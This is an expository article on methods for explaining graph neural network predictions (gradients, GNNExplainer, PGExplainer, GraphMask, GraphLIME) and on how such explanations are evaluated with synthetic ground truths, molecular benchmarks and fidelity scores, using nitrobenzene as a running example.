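# Evaluating explanations of graph neural networks, and whether adversarial training makes them reliable

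## Graph neural networks and the explanations made for them

A graph neural network (GNN) is a neural network that takes as input a graph, which is a set of objects (nodes) and connections between pairs of them (edges). People use GNNs on molecules, social networks and records of financial transactions, all of which have this form. The network computes a list of numbers for each node, called its representation, by repeatedly combining the node's numbers with those of its neighbours. It then makes its prediction from these representations.

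Like other neural networks, a graph neural network makes predictions without giving reasons. An explainer scores the nodes, edges or features of the input by their importance to a single prediction. Most explainers are post-hoc, meaning that they are applied after training to a model that was not designed to explain itself. Their output is hard to check by eye. Anyone can see whether a highlighted patch of a photograph covers the dog, but Pope, Kolouri and colleagues point out in *Explainability Methods for Graph Convolutional Neural Networks* that non-experts have no such intuition about which part of a graph matters. Systematic comparisons of explainers give mixed results, as He and Mishne (2025) observe in *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients*, and simple gradient methods often beat newer and more elaborate ones. In *Reliable Graph Neural Network Explanations Through Adversarial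 Training*, Loveland, Hiszpanski and colleagues (2021) proposed changing the model instead of the explainer. They hoped that adversarial training, which fits a model to worst-case altered inputs, would produce models that existing methods could explain more reliably.

### Graphs, labels and a small molecule

For a graph with $n$ nodes, the adjacency matrix $A$ is an $n \times n$ table with a 1 in row $i$ and column $j$ if an edge joins nodes $i$ and $j$, and a 0 otherwise. The node features form a second table, $X$, with one row of numbers for each node. In node classification the model gives each node a label, such as the subject of a paper in a citation network, while in graph classification it gives one label to the whole graph.

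Molecules are the standard case of graph classification, with atoms as nodes and chemical bonds as edges. They suit the study of explanations because chemists already have a theory of which parts matter. Clusters of atoms called functional groups give a molecule particular properties, and in *Discovering Molecular Functional Groups Using Graph Convolutional Neural Networks*, Pope, Kolouri and colleagues (2018) aimed to find these groups automatically with explainers. A popular test set, MUTAG, holds 4,337 molecules labelled by whether they cause mutations in a bacterium. Nitro groups (a nitrogen atom bonded to two oxygens, NO₂) and amino groups (NH₂) on carbon rings are known to cause these mutations.

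We use nitrobenzene as a running example. Without its hydrogens, it has nine atoms: six carbons in a ring, C1 to C6, and a nitro group made of two oxygens and a nitrogen bonded to C1. It also has nine edges: six in the ring, the C1–N bond, and two N–O bonds. Each atom's feature row has three entries, for carbon, nitrogen and oxygen, with a 1 for the atom's element and 0s elsewhere. We assume that a trained GNN labels this molecule mutagenic and that the nitro group determines the true label. These are assumptions for the example, not claims about toxicology. A good explanation would presumably mark the two N–O bonds and none of the bonds in the ring.

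### From graph to prediction

*GNNExplainer* (Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2019) describes a GNN layer as three operations. Each node's neighbours send it messages computed from their current representations, the node aggregates these messages into one, and an update function combines the result with the node's previous representation. This scheme is generally called message passing.

The graph convolutional network (GCN) of Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, is a simple and very common version. With two layers, for node classification, the whole model is

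$$Z = \text{softmax}\left(\hat{A}\;\text{ReLU}\left(\hat{A} X W^{(0)}\right) W^{(1)}\right).$$

Here $\hat{A} = \tilde{D}^{-1/2}\tilde{A}\tilde{D}^{-1/2}$, where $\tilde{A}$ is the adjacency matrix with an added edge from every node to itself, so that each node keeps some of its own information. $\tilde{D}$ is the diagonal matrix that holds each node's edge count, including the self-edge. Dividing by $\tilde{D}$ keeps nodes with many edges from dominating the others. $W^{(0)}$ and $W^{(1)}$ are the weights learned in training.

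The first layer, the innermost part of the formula, replaces each atom's features with a weighted sum of its own and its neighbours' features, multiplies the sum by $W^{(0)}$, and sets negative values to zero (the ReLU). In nitrobenzene, counting self-edges, the nitrogen has four edges and each oxygen has two, so the nitrogen's sum takes a quarter of its own features, a quarter of C1's, and $1/\sqrt{8} \approx 0.35$ of each oxygen's. The resulting row is about 0.25 carbon, 0.25 nitrogen and 0.71 oxygen. No other atom in the molecule has a row like that, and training can produce weights that respond to it. The second layer does the same with the new representations, and the softmax turns each node's final scores into probabilities.

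Two layers carry information two steps, so the oxygens affect C1 but nothing further round the ring. The representation of C4, on the far side, depends only on carbon atoms. Ying and colleagues use the term computation graph for the part of the input that can reach a given node, and any explanation of that node's prediction has to lie inside it. Graph classification adds a readout step, in which the model pools all the node representations, for example by averaging them, into one list of numbers and passes it to a final classifier. Any atom in the molecule can then be part of the explanation.

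### Gradients and GradCAM

The oldest approach asks how much the output would move if the input moved slightly. Let $y^c$ be the model's score for class $c$ before the softmax, and $X_n$ the feature row of node $n$. The plain or "vanilla" gradient method differentiates one with respect to the other, discards negative values, and takes the size of what remains as the importance of node $n$:

$$L^c_{\text{Gradient}}[n] = \left\lVert \text{ReLU}\left(\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial X_n}\right) \right\rVert.$$

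The calculation takes a single backward pass through the network. It also works for edges if each 1 in the adjacency matrix is treated as an adjustable weight $\omega_{ij}$ and the output is differentiated with respect to that weight. The method's weakness is that a gradient measures the effect of a very small change, while an atom or bond is either present or absent. The gradient at a nitrogen atom describes the effect of slightly reducing the input that marks it as nitrogen, and it can be near zero even when deleting the atom would reverse the prediction. Occlusion avoids this problem by deleting one edge, running the model again, and recording the change in the output.

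GradCAM, which Pope and colleagues carried over from image networks, looks at the features that a layer has computed instead of the raw input. It first finds how much each feature matters to the class, by averaging the gradient over all $N$ nodes, and then scores a node by how strongly it carries the features that matter:

$$\alpha^{c}_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial F_{k,n}}, \qquad L^c_{\text{GradCAM}}[n] = \text{ReLU}\left(\sum_k \alpha^{c}_k F_{k,n}\right),$$

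where $F_{k,n}$ is the value of feature $k$ at node $n$. If some feature in the last layer responds to "nitrogen surrounded by oxygen" and raises the mutagenic score, the nitrogen atom lights up. But a last-layer representation already mixes in everything two steps away, so a high score at C1 may really come from the oxygens. Both methods score nodes, and neither returns bonds unless the user converts the scores.

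### A mask for each prediction: GNNExplainer

Ying and colleagues wanted an explanation that was itself a piece of the graph. Their explainer searches for a small subgraph $G_S$, with node features $X_S$, that has the greatest mutual information with the model's prediction $Y$:

$$\max_{G_S}\; MI\big(Y, (G_S, X_S)\big) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid G = G_S, X = X_S).$$

$H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The first term is fixed once the model is trained, so the task reduces to finding the subgraph on which the model is least uncertain. Nitrobenzene has $2^9 = 512$ subsets of edges and one could try them all, but a graph with a hundred edges has about $10^{30}$. GNNExplainer replaces the yes-or-no choice for each edge with a mask, a list of weights between 0 and 1, and then proceeds by gradient descent:

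1. Give every edge a free number and squash it with the sigmoid function $\sigma$ into a weight between 0 and 1. Call the table of free numbers $M$.
2. Multiply the adjacency matrix by these weights, $A \odot \sigma(M)$, so that each message travels at partial strength, and run the unchanged GNN on the result.
3. Compute a loss, adjust $M$ to reduce it, and repeat.
4. Throw away the edges with low weights.

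Low entropy only means confidence in some label, so in practice the loss is the cross-entropy with the label that the model originally predicted, $\hat{y}$. Most implementations, as He and Mishne set out, add two penalties. With $\Omega = \sigma(M)$,

$$\min_{M}\; -\log P\big(Y = \hat{y} \mid A \odot \Omega, X\big) + \alpha \lVert \Omega \rVert_1 + \beta H(\Omega).$$

The $\alpha$ term penalizes the total weight kept, which makes the explanation small, and the $\beta$ term pushes each weight towards 0 or 1. A second mask, over feature columns, can identify which features matter at the same time.

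On nitrobenzene, an explainer might give a score of 0.9 to each N–O bond, 0.7 to C1–N, 0.3 to each of the two ring bonds at C1 and 0.1 to the rest. These scores must then be cut down to an explanatory subgraph. The evaluation framework GraphFramEx, which *PowerGraph* (2024) applies to models of electricity grids, lists three ways to do this: keep a fixed share of the edges, keep those above a threshold, or keep the $k$ highest (top-$k$). Top-2 gives exactly the nitro group, top-3 adds the bond to the ring, and a threshold of 0.2 also adds the two ring bonds at C1. For MUTAG, Ying and colleagues set the size at ten, which would return all nine edges of this molecule. The reported explanation depends on the cut as well as the explainer, and there is no natural size to choose.

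He and Mishne proved that if raising an edge's weight always raises the score for the predicted class, anywhere between 0 and 1, the mutual-information objective drives that weight to 1. If raising it always lowers the score, the objective drives it to 0. Under these conditions, GNNExplainer does little more than follow the sign of the edge gradient, and they found that the conditions hold surprisingly often in practice. As a result, an edge that lowers the score and an edge that has no effect can both end up with a weight of 0.

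### Mask generators trained on many graphs

GNNExplainer starts afresh for each prediction, usually from random weights. PGExplainer, by Luo, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network*, trains one small neural network to write masks for all graphs. For each edge it takes the final GNN representations of the two endpoints, $\mathbf{z}_i$ and $\mathbf{z}_j$, and outputs a score $\omega_{ij}$; to explain one node's label it also takes that node's representation. During training it draws a random mask from the scores,

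$$\hat{e}_{ij} = \sigma\left(\frac{\log \epsilon - \log(1-\epsilon) + \omega_{ij}}{\tau}\right), \qquad \epsilon \sim \text{Uniform}(0,1),$$

runs the GNN on the masked graph, and adjusts the small network so that the prediction stays close to the original. The temperature $\tau$ controls how nearly the sampled weights are 0 or 1, and the formula exists to let gradients pass through what is otherwise a coin toss per edge. After training, a new molecule needs one quick pass, and Luo and colleagues measured speeds up to 108 times those of GNNExplainer. The two N–O bonds of nitrobenzene, whose endpoints have identical representations, necessarily get identical scores, which a separately fitted mask does not guarantee. PGExplainer explains structure only and ignores features.

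Schlichtkrull, De Cao and Titov (2020), in *Interpreting Graph Neural Networks for NLP With Differentiable Edge Masking*, introduced a stricter relative, GraphMask. It places a gate $z^{(k)}_{u,v}$, as near to a strict 0 or 1 as training allows, on every edge at every layer $k$, so an edge can matter in the first layer and be superfluous in the second. A closed gate does not delete the message $m^{(k)}_{u,v}$ but swaps it for a learned constant $b^{(k)}$:

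$$\tilde{m}^{(k)}_{u,v} = z^{(k)}_{u,v}\, m^{(k)}_{u,v} + \big(1 - z^{(k)}_{u,v}\big)\, b^{(k)}.$$

The swap matters because a GNN may be disrupted merely by a node having fewer neighbours than usual, whatever those neighbours contain. Training keeps as few gates open as possible while holding the change in the model's output within a tolerance $\beta$. As in PGExplainer, a small shared network sets the gates, but at each layer it receives only the information available to the GNN at that layer.

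Sharing is meant to prevent a failure that Schlichtkrull and colleagues call hindsight bias. They built a task in which a model must decide whether a star-shaped graph has more edges of one colour than of another. Every edge of either colour is relevant, because the model has to compare the counts. But a search run on a single example, given the answer "more black", can keep one black edge and still get that answer. The edges GNNExplainer returned were all relevant, but they made up only 16.8% of the relevant ones. GraphMask found 100%, with 98.8% precision. When the researchers fitted GraphMask's gates separately to each example, its recall fell to 26.2%, which points to the separate fitting as the cause, rather than some other difference between the two methods. The toy task was designed to expose this fault, but the fault is general, because the smallest subgraph that reproduces an answer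 is not necessarily what the model used to reach it.

### Surrogate models

A surrogate is a simple model fitted to imitate the complicated one in the neighbourhood of a single prediction. GraphLIME, by Huang, Yamada and colleagues (2020), in *GraphLIME*, does this for node classification. To explain the label of one paper in a citation network, it gathers all papers within $N$ links, records each one's features (which words occur in it) and the probability that the GNN assigns to it, and then selects the words that best account for the probabilities. The selection method, HSIC Lasso, builds a table of how similar the papers are in the GNN's output and another such table for each word, and looks for a sparse, non-negative combination of the word tables that reproduces the output table:

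$$\min_{\beta \ge 0}\; \tfrac{1}{2}\Big\lVert \bar{L} - \sum_{k} \beta_k \bar{K}^{(k)} \Big\rVert_F^2 + \rho \lVert \beta \rVert_1.$$

The explanation is the $K$ words with the largest coefficients. Because the tables can capture curved as well as straight-line relationships, GraphLIME works on models where a linear surrogate would fail. It returns only features, not edges, which is why *Structural Explanations for Graph Neural Networks using HSIC* (2023) extends it. When two words always appear together, GraphLIME tends to keep only one, and because it uses only inputs and outputs, it can't determine which one the GNN relies on.

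### Models that explain themselves

A self-explainable GNN builds the selection into the model. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues, 2025) writes it as $g(G) = f(q(G))$, where an extractor $q$ scores the edges and cuts the graph down to a subgraph, by threshold or top-$k$, and a classifier $f$ predicts from that subgraph. Training rewards correct labels. Some objectives also penalise the size of the selection, and others penalise edge scores for departing from an uninformative default value shared by all edges. Unlike in a post-hoc explainer, the selection helps produce the prediction, so changing it can change the label.

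Azzolin and colleagues show that using the explanation as the classifier's input does not settle whether it can be trusted. Assuming perfect accuracy and all-or-nothing selection, they prove that common training objectives lead to the smallest subgraph that yields the same label. For example, in a nitrobenzene with a second nitro group on the ring, one nitro group is enough for the label "mutagenic", so the model may present one and omit the other. Deleting the presented group would leave the label unchanged, so the explanation is sufficient for the prediction but not necessary.

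### Three questions for an evaluator

Suppose oxygen-rich molecules happened to be mutagenic more often in the training data, and the GNN learned simply to count oxygen atoms. One explainer marks the whole nitro group of nitrobenzene, and another marks only the two oxygens. A chemist would prefer the first explanation, but the second correctly identifies what the model used.

Whether an explanation matches the world and whether it matches the model are separate questions, and researchers differ over which to ask. *RAW-Explainer* (2025), a method for finding the patterns behind facts in knowledge graphs, is designed to find whatever in the graph supports the true label. In *Measuring What Matters*, Nerini, Zaffaroni and colleagues (2026) argue that explanations must reflect the model's behaviour, since a model may have picked up patterns that no human labelled. Nerini and colleagues are surely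 right when the goal is to audit a model. A chemist looking for new functional groups needs an explanation that matches both the world and the model, so the model must have learned real chemistry and the explainer must report what it learned. If the highlighted atoms turn out to be wrong, that result alone does not show whether the model or the explainer failed.

Even judging whether an explanation matches the real world requires someone to decide which features count. Ying and colleagues credited GNNExplainer with correctly finding the carbon ring and the NO₂ and NH₂ groups in MUTAG, a dataset of molecules. Luo and colleagues counted the ring as a mistake on the same dataset because rings also occur in harmless molecules. Artificial datasets remove this particular doubt because they are built so that planted motifs, which are small patterns, determine the label.

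An explanation should also be stable, meaning that it stays the same under changes that should not matter. Li, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Graph Neural Network Explanations are Fragile*, found that an attacker can alter a few edges so that the GNN still predicts correctly but the explainer produces a drastically different explanation. Nerini and colleagues use "stability" more narrowly, to mean agreement between repeated runs on an identical input. An explainer with random starting weights can fail that test even without an attacker. Stability is of little use without faithfulness to the model. An explainer that always marked the atoms with the most bonds would give the same answer on every run, and on nitrobenzene it would pick the nitrogen and C1, which is a plausible answer, without using the GNN at all.

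It is also hard to judge whether a change to a graph is "irrelevant". The usual test is whether the predicted label stays the same, but a model can predict the same label for different reasons. For example, adding a second nitro group to nitrobenzene leaves the label as "mutagenic" but doubles the evidence for it, so a change in the explanation would be correct.

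## Comparing explanations with a known answer

The most direct way to judge an explanation is to compare it with the correct one. Real data rarely come with a correct explanation, so researchers build artificial datasets by generating a random background graph, attaching copies of a motif to it, and labeling the nodes or graphs by the motif. Ying and colleagues introduced one such dataset, BA-Shapes, along with GNNExplainer. Its motif is a five-node "house" (a square with a triangular roof), and a node's label depends on whether it belongs to a house. BA-2Motifs, from Luo and colleagues, labels whole graphs by whether they contain a house or a cycle.

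The evaluator then trains a GNN on these labels, runs the explainer on its predictions, and measures how much of the motif the explainer recovers. This tests the explainer only if the GNN uses the motif, which the procedure doesn't guarantee, because training rewards correct labels however the model reaches them.

### The Jaccard score

Agarwal, Queen and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating explainability for graph neural networks*, call their measure of agreement graph explanation accuracy (GEA). It uses the Jaccard index, which is the number of items that two sets share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. For a ground-truth mask $M^g$ and an explainer's mask $M^p$, both made up of 0s and 1s,

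$$\text{JAC}(M^g, M^p) = \frac{TP}{TP + FP + FN},$$

where $TP$ counts the true edges that the explainer marked, $FP$ the edges that it marked wrongly, and $FN$ the true edges that it missed. The same formula works for nodes or features.

A house has six edges, four in the square and two in the roof. Suppose an explainer marks five edges, four of which belong to the house. Then $TP = 4$, $FP = 1$ and $FN = 2$, and the score is $4/7$, or 0.57. The formula excludes the background edges that the explainer correctly left unmarked. Including them would make the score misleadingly high, because in a graph of 100 edges this explainer classifies 97 correctly.

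The formula requires yes-or-no masks, so the score depends on the cutoff the evaluator applies to the explainer's output. In the nitrobenzene example, keeping the top two edges gives a score of 1, keeping the top three gives $2/3$, and using the threshold of 0.2, which keeps five edges, gives $2/5$.

Some graphs have several valid answers. A molecule may carry both a nitro and an amino group, either of which would account for its label. Agarwal and colleagues therefore collect the valid masks in a set $\zeta$ and take the best match:

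$$\text{GEA}(\zeta, M^p) = \max_{M^g \in \zeta} \text{JAC}(M^g, M^p).$$

### How the known answer can mislead

*When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* (Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer, 2021) identified several pitfalls in this kind of comparison, and later benchmarks have largely been designed to avoid them.

On some datasets, a trivial explanation, produced without using the model at all, can score well. *B-XAIC Dataset* (Proszewska, Danel and Rymarczyk, 2025) includes a task in which the model must tell whether a molecule has more than four rings. The relevant part of the molecule contains 64% of its atoms on average, so an explainer that marked every atom would get an average Jaccard score of 0.64. The paper uses a different score, under which this explainer would do no better than chance. A Jaccard score therefore means little without the score of a random or trivial explanation on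 the same data for comparison.

Redundant evidence has the opposite effect and makes good explanations look bad. In the nitrobenzene with two nitro groups, the ground truth lists four N–O bonds, so an explainer that correctly reports the two bonds the model relied on scores only $2/4$. *GNNInterpreter* (2022) describes a more general problem, which is that comparing an explanation with only one of several true ones can make it look weaker than it is. Scoring the explanation against each valid answer and keeping the highest score fixes this, but it also gives full marks to a wrong explanation, such as one that marks the second nitro group when the model relied on the first.

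Müller, Martinkus and colleagues (2022), in *DT+GNN*, found a case of surplus evidence. They train a GNN whose nodes can take only a few discrete states, then replace each of its internal networks with a decision tree, so that anyone can read the rule the model follows. In one of their datasets, Tree-Cycle, cycles hang from a balanced binary tree and the model must identify the nodes on the cycles. Only the root of such a tree has exactly two neighbours, whereas nodes on a cycle usually have two. The model learned to select nodes whose neighbours have two neighbours each, and it reached 100% accuracy with too few layers for any node to receive information from a whole cycle. A correct explanation for one node consists of its neighbours' neighbours, but an explainer that returned exactly those would score lower for omitting the rest of the cycle.

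The third pitfall is a model that never learned the motif. Accurate models can have this problem too, although Agarwal and colleagues describe it as one of weak predictors. On BA-2Motifs, the decision trees of Müller and colleagues again reached 100% accuracy, and their final rule was to answer "house" if at least five nodes looked like part of a house and "cycle" otherwise. The model had no rule for recognizing a cycle. Its "cycle" answer is a default set by its constants (its bias terms), so arguably no part of the input deserves credit, yet the benchmark treats the cycle as the correct explanation.

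The correct answer is even less clear for MUTAG. Müller and colleagues point out that several papers use this name for Mutagenicity, a dataset of 4,337 molecules, when MUTAG is a different dataset of about 200. Every molecule in the smaller dataset contains a nitro group (NO₂), so the group's presence cannot separate the classes. A simple rule that counts the bonds on each atom gets 89% of the labels right. If a model relies on this kind of rule, scoring its explanations by whether they find NO₂ would compare them with the wrong answer.

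*Faithful and Consistent Graph Neural Network Explanations with Rationale Alignment* (2023) turns this problem into a test. Its MixMotif dataset has 3,000 graphs in each version, and a setting $\gamma$ controls how strongly each motif is associated with one type of background graph. At $\gamma = 0$, the background carries no information and the model should rely on the motif. At $\gamma = 0.7$, the model can learn to rely on the background instead. Nobody knows the exact correct explanation for a model trained at $\gamma = 0.7$, but a good explainer should expose that model's bias. An explainer that still returned the motif would keep a high Jaccard score even though it was wrong about the model.

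Faber and colleagues also released code for three benchmarks of their own, called infection, community and saturation. *Relevant Walk Search for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (2026) still uses a version of infection. The nodes are people in a random directed graph, 2% of them start out as carriers, and at each step every carrier infects its neighbours with a fixed probability. A GNN learns to predict who will be infected after a given number of steps. The simulation records the chain of infections that reached each person, and this chain serves as the ground truth. There can still be redundancy, because two chains may lead to the same person. In their version of the task, He and Mishne explained only nodes with a single possible infection path.

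### ShapeGGen and GraphXAI

Agarwal and colleagues designed a generator, ShapeGGen, to avoid all three pitfalls, and packaged it with real datasets, explainers and metrics in a library called GraphXAI. Their standard dataset, SG-Base, starts from 1,200 houses. The generator grows a small subgraph around each house by adding nodes, which attach preferentially to nodes that already have many edges. It then joins the subgraphs, rejecting any edge that would put a node next to too many houses. The resulting graph has 13,150 nodes. Each node's label is the number of houses, one or two, that touch its immediate neighbourhood. Four of each node's eleven features correlate with the label, and the rest are noise.

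The ground truth for a node includes every house-shaped motif within the model's reach, which is three steps in SG-Base, so there is one correct answer instead of several competing ones. The generator can also vary the sizes of the motif and the graph so that random guessing does not recover the answer. Agarwal and colleagues report results for random explanations alongside the real ones.

Two doubts remain about the design. The label depends only on houses that touch a node's immediate neighbourhood, but the ground truth includes houses up to three steps away, so an explainer may be penalised for leaving out a house that did not affect the label. Some features also correlate with the label, so a GNN could predict well partly from them and rely less on the houses. The generator determines which parts of the graph are informative, but not which of them a trained model uses.

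Agarwal and colleagues compared explainers on a three-layer graph isomorphism network (GIN), a GNN in which each node adds up its neighbours' messages instead of averaging them. They counted the top 25% of each explainer's scores as marked. The table gives the resulting GEA for some of the explainers. SubgraphX searches through candidate subgraphs and rates each by its Shapley value, the average difference it makes to the prediction when combined with different parts of the surrounding graph.

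| Explainer | SG-Base, nodes | SG-Base, edges | MUTAG | Benzene | Fluoride-carbonyl |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.148 | 0.135 | 0.044 | 0.108 | 0.087 |
| Gradient | 0.193 | – | 0.022 | 0.122 | 0.132 |
| GradCAM | 0.222 | – | 0.085 | 0.291 | 0.005 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.102 | 0.152 | 0.031 | 0.129 | 0.094 |
| PGExplainer | 0.194 | 0.117 | 0.046 | 0.169 | 0.079 |
| SubgraphX | 0.324 | 0.271 | 0.039 | 0.371 | 0.008 |

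The last three columns are molecular datasets. "MUTAG" here is another version of that dataset, containing only the 1,768 of the 4,337 molecules whose labels agree with the presence or absence of certain known toxic groups. In Benzene, the model predicts whether a molecule contains a benzene ring, and in Fluoride-carbonyl, whether it contains both a fluorine atom and a carbon–oxygen double bond.

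Agarwal and colleagues conclude that SubgraphX is on average 145.95% more accurate than the other methods across the ShapeGGen datasets, but this is a relative lead over very low scores. SubgraphX's best result on SG-Base is 0.324, and GNNExplainer's node explanations score below random ones. The ranking does not carry over to molecules. SubgraphX and GradCAM lead on Benzene, but both score close to zero on Fluoride-carbonyl, far below chance. To score that low, they must be systematically marking other atoms, either because the model relies on those atoms or because both explainers err in the same way. The scores alone are not enough to tell which explanation is correct.

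Part of the difference between columns comes from the 25% rule. The MUTAG molecules average 29 atoms, so the rule marks about seven. If the true answer is a nitro group, which has three atoms, even a perfect ranking scores only $3/7$, or 0.43. In Benzene, the rule marks about five atoms and the ring has six, so the highest possible score is about 0.83. The best MUTAG score, 0.085, is still far below 0.43.

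### Correct and incorrect predictions

If a model's mistakes come from not using the motif, explanations of its mistakes should be less accurate than explanations of its correct answers. Li, Geisler and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Explainable Graph Neural Networks Under Fire* before using drops in explanation accuracy to measure attacks on explainers. They generated seven ShapeGGen datasets with between 59 and 1,018 nodes, trained a two-layer GCN on each, and explained its predictions with PGExplainer. They then compared the distributions of explanation accuracy for correctly classified and misclassified nodes. They found no notable difference, and present this as evidence that misclassified nodes are fair test cases.

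The result is useful, but it does not address the main worry about weak models. Li, Geisler and colleagues trained each GCN close to its best possible performance to avoid that pitfall, and they compared nodes within one well-trained model. Such a model may use the houses around a node but miscount them and give the wrong label, and an explanation that marks the houses would then correctly explain a wrong prediction. They did not test a model that had never learned about houses, which would be a different case.

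They also split the nodes by the model's confidence. Nodes that the GCN classified with a probability of at least 0.9 tended to have lower explanation accuracy than the others, so keeping only the most confident predictions is not enough to make the test fair.

The datasets had a larger effect. With houses as the motif, PGExplainer's average accuracy was 0.641 when the subgraphs had about six nodes and 0.494 when they had about ten. Joining the larger subgraphs more densely lowered it to 0.439 and then 0.306. Replacing the houses with circles made little difference, changing the accuracy from 0.494 to 0.469. The difference between a PGExplainer score of 0.3 on one graph and 0.6 on another may therefore reflect only the amount of background around the motif.

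### Simple rules on real molecules

Synthetic graphs may be a poor guide to real ones. In *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, Chaszczewicz (2023) cautions that image explainers that succeed on data with a known answer will not necessarily succeed on the real dataset someone cares about. Proszewska and colleagues' B-XAIC benchmark combines realistic data with known answers by labeling 50,000 real, drug-like molecules from a public database according to rules about their structure.

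The seven tasks are yes-or-no questions about a molecule. Three are about whether it contains particular elements, one each for boron, phosphorus and any halogen. Two are about larger patterns, indole (a pair of fused rings) and PAINS (a list of 480 structures known to cause false positives in drug screening). The last two are whether the molecule has more than four rings and whether any ring has more than six atoms.

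Proszewska and colleagues score explanations differently depending on whether the pattern is present. When it is present, they use the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen atom in the pattern gets a higher score than a randomly chosen atom outside it. Random ranking gives 0.5 on average and perfect ranking gives 1, and no threshold is needed to separate important atoms from unimportant ones. When the pattern is absent, no atom is more important than any other, so the explainer passes if none of its scores is a statistical outlier. A Jaccard score is unsuitable for this case because the ground truth is empty, so marking any atoms, however few, gives a score of zero.

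They tested whether their models had learned the rules. Their best model, a GIN, had a weighted F1 score (an average over the two classes that accounts for both false alarms and misses) above 92% on every task. They then replaced the relevant atoms with carbon. F1 fell from 99.8% to zero for boron and from 99.3% to 8.6% for indole, as expected if the model used those atoms. For PAINS it fell only from 94.0% to 39.6%, so the model probably relied partly on something else. For the three single-atom tasks and indole, the model also recognized the patterns almost perfectly in chemically impossible molecules assembled from random atoms.

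Even so, no explainer did well both when the pattern was present and when it was absent. For atoms, guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method, was best at locating a pattern that was present (0.87), but it passed the test for absent patterns only 41% of the time. Plain gradients scored 0.85 and 51% on the same two tests. PGMExplainer, which fits a probabilistic model to the effects of altering nodes, scored only 0.76 when the pattern was present but passed 98% of the time when it was absent, and SubgraphX was similar, at 0.74 and 94%. GNNExplainer scored 0.67 and 68%. For bonds, PGExplainer was best at locating patterns (0.72), but it passed the test for absent patterns only 2% of the time because it almost always singled out some bond.

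Proszewska and colleagues repeated the atom-level evaluation on correct predictions only. Scores changed by at most 0.06, except that an explainer called Deconvolution scored 0.26 higher at locating PAINS patterns. This agrees with what Li, Geisler and colleagues found on synthetic graphs.

Across the architectures that Proszewska and colleagues trained, the correlation between a model's performance and the quality of its atom-level explanations was 0.50 for PAINS, 0.73 for large rings, 0.80 for indole and 0.93 for counting rings. It was near zero for the single-atom tasks, where almost every model was close to perfect. These correlations come from only a handful of architectures, but they fit the original concern about weak models. Replacing a good model with a poor one can change an explainer's score a great deal, even though discarding the good model's occasional mistakes hardly changes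 it.

### Whose fault is a low score?

The boron task is close to a clean test of an explainer because the model is almost never wrong, it fails completely when the boron is replaced, and there is usually only one atom to find. If an explainer ranks other atoms above the boron, the explainer is wrong.

On the large-ring task, the GIN reached a weighted F1 of 93.0%, but a model that always predicted "no" would already reach about 91.6%, because only 5.68% of the molecules have a ring of more than six atoms. When Proszewska and colleagues gave both classes equal weight, the GIN's F1 was only 70%. An explainer that fails to highlight the large ring may therefore accurately reflect a model that often does not detect it. A high overall score for the model is not enough to show that the explainer is wrong. The evaluator also needs evidence that the model depends on the planted part, such as the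 carbon substitution, and cannot predict the label from something else.

The failures on absent patterns are also less clear-cut than the pass rates suggest. Proszewska and colleagues note that a model's output can be more sensitive to some atoms than others even when none of them is relevant. A gradient method that highlights some of these atoms may therefore describe the model correctly but still mislead a chemist who reads the highlights as reasons for the prediction.

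Running several explainers on the same trained model gives further evidence. If one recovers the planted answer, and could not have done so without using the model, then the model contained the information and the others missed it. He and Mishne give an example from a task by Faber and colleagues in which some edges count against a label. Edge gradients recovered the ground truth, while GNNExplainer kept only the edges that supported the label. When He and Mishne used GNNExplainer to explain the opposite label, it kept the opposing edges and removed the others. The model had therefore used both kinds of edge, and GNNExplainer had left one kind out each time because of its objective.

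## Measuring faithfulness by removing or keeping parts of the graph

Evaluators can test an explanation on the model itself, without knowing the correct explanation. If the explanation identifies the part of the graph that led to a prediction, removing that part should change the prediction, and keeping only that part should preserve it.

### Fid+, Fid− and the size of an explanation

Let $f(G)_y$ be the probability that the model gives to its predicted label $y$ on the graph $G$. Let $G_S$ be the explanatory subgraph and $G \setminus G_S$ what remains without it. The two fidelity scores are

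$$\text{Fid}_+ = f(G)_y - f(G \setminus G_S)_y, \qquad \text{Fid}_- = f(G)_y - f(G_S)_y,$$

usually averaged over many graphs. A high Fid+ suggests that the prediction needed the explanation, and a low Fid− suggests that the explanation was enough for it. Rathee, Anand and colleagues (2022), in *BAGEL*, call the same two quantities comprehensiveness and sufficiency, so a good explanation has, confusingly, a low "sufficiency".

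Other versions compare predicted labels instead of probabilities. *A Survey of Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) describes one that reports how often the model gives the explanation alone the same label as the full graph. Some researchers also set $y$ to the true label instead of the predicted one. On a misclassified graph, the scores then measure support for a label the model did not choose.

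Suppose a model gives nitrobenzene a probability of 0.90 of being mutagenic, and an explainer marks the two N–O bonds. Without these bonds the probability is 0.40, and with only these bonds it is 0.85. Fid+ is then $0.90 - 0.40 = 0.50$, and Fid− is $0.90 - 0.85 = 0.05$. *GraphFramEx* (2022) combines the two into a characterization score, which is a weighted harmonic mean of Fid+ and $1 - \text{Fid}_-$:

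$$\text{charact} = \frac{w_+ + w_-}{\dfrac{w_+}{\text{Fid}_+} + \dfrac{w_-}{1 - \text{Fid}_-}}.$$

With equal weights, the example gives $2 / (1/0.50 + 1/0.95) \approx 0.66$. A harmonic mean stays close to the smaller of its two parts. In the molecule with two nitro groups, removing one group might lower the probability only to 0.85, and keeping only that group might also give 0.85. Fid+ and Fid− would both be 0.05, so the characterization score would be about 0.10, while the ordinary average of Fid+ and 1 − Fid− would be 0.50. An evaluator who only wants a sufficient explanation can give more weight to $w_-$.

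Neither fidelity score accounts for the explanation's size. If an explainer returns the whole molecule, Fid− is zero, and Fid+ compares the molecule with a graph that has no edges. An explainer that returns five bonds can therefore score better than one that returns two just by including more of the graph. So evaluators also report sparsity, the share of edges that the explanation leaves out, and compare explainers at the same sparsity. An explanation containing two of nitrobenzene's nine bonds has a sparsity of $1 - 2/9 \approx 0.78$.

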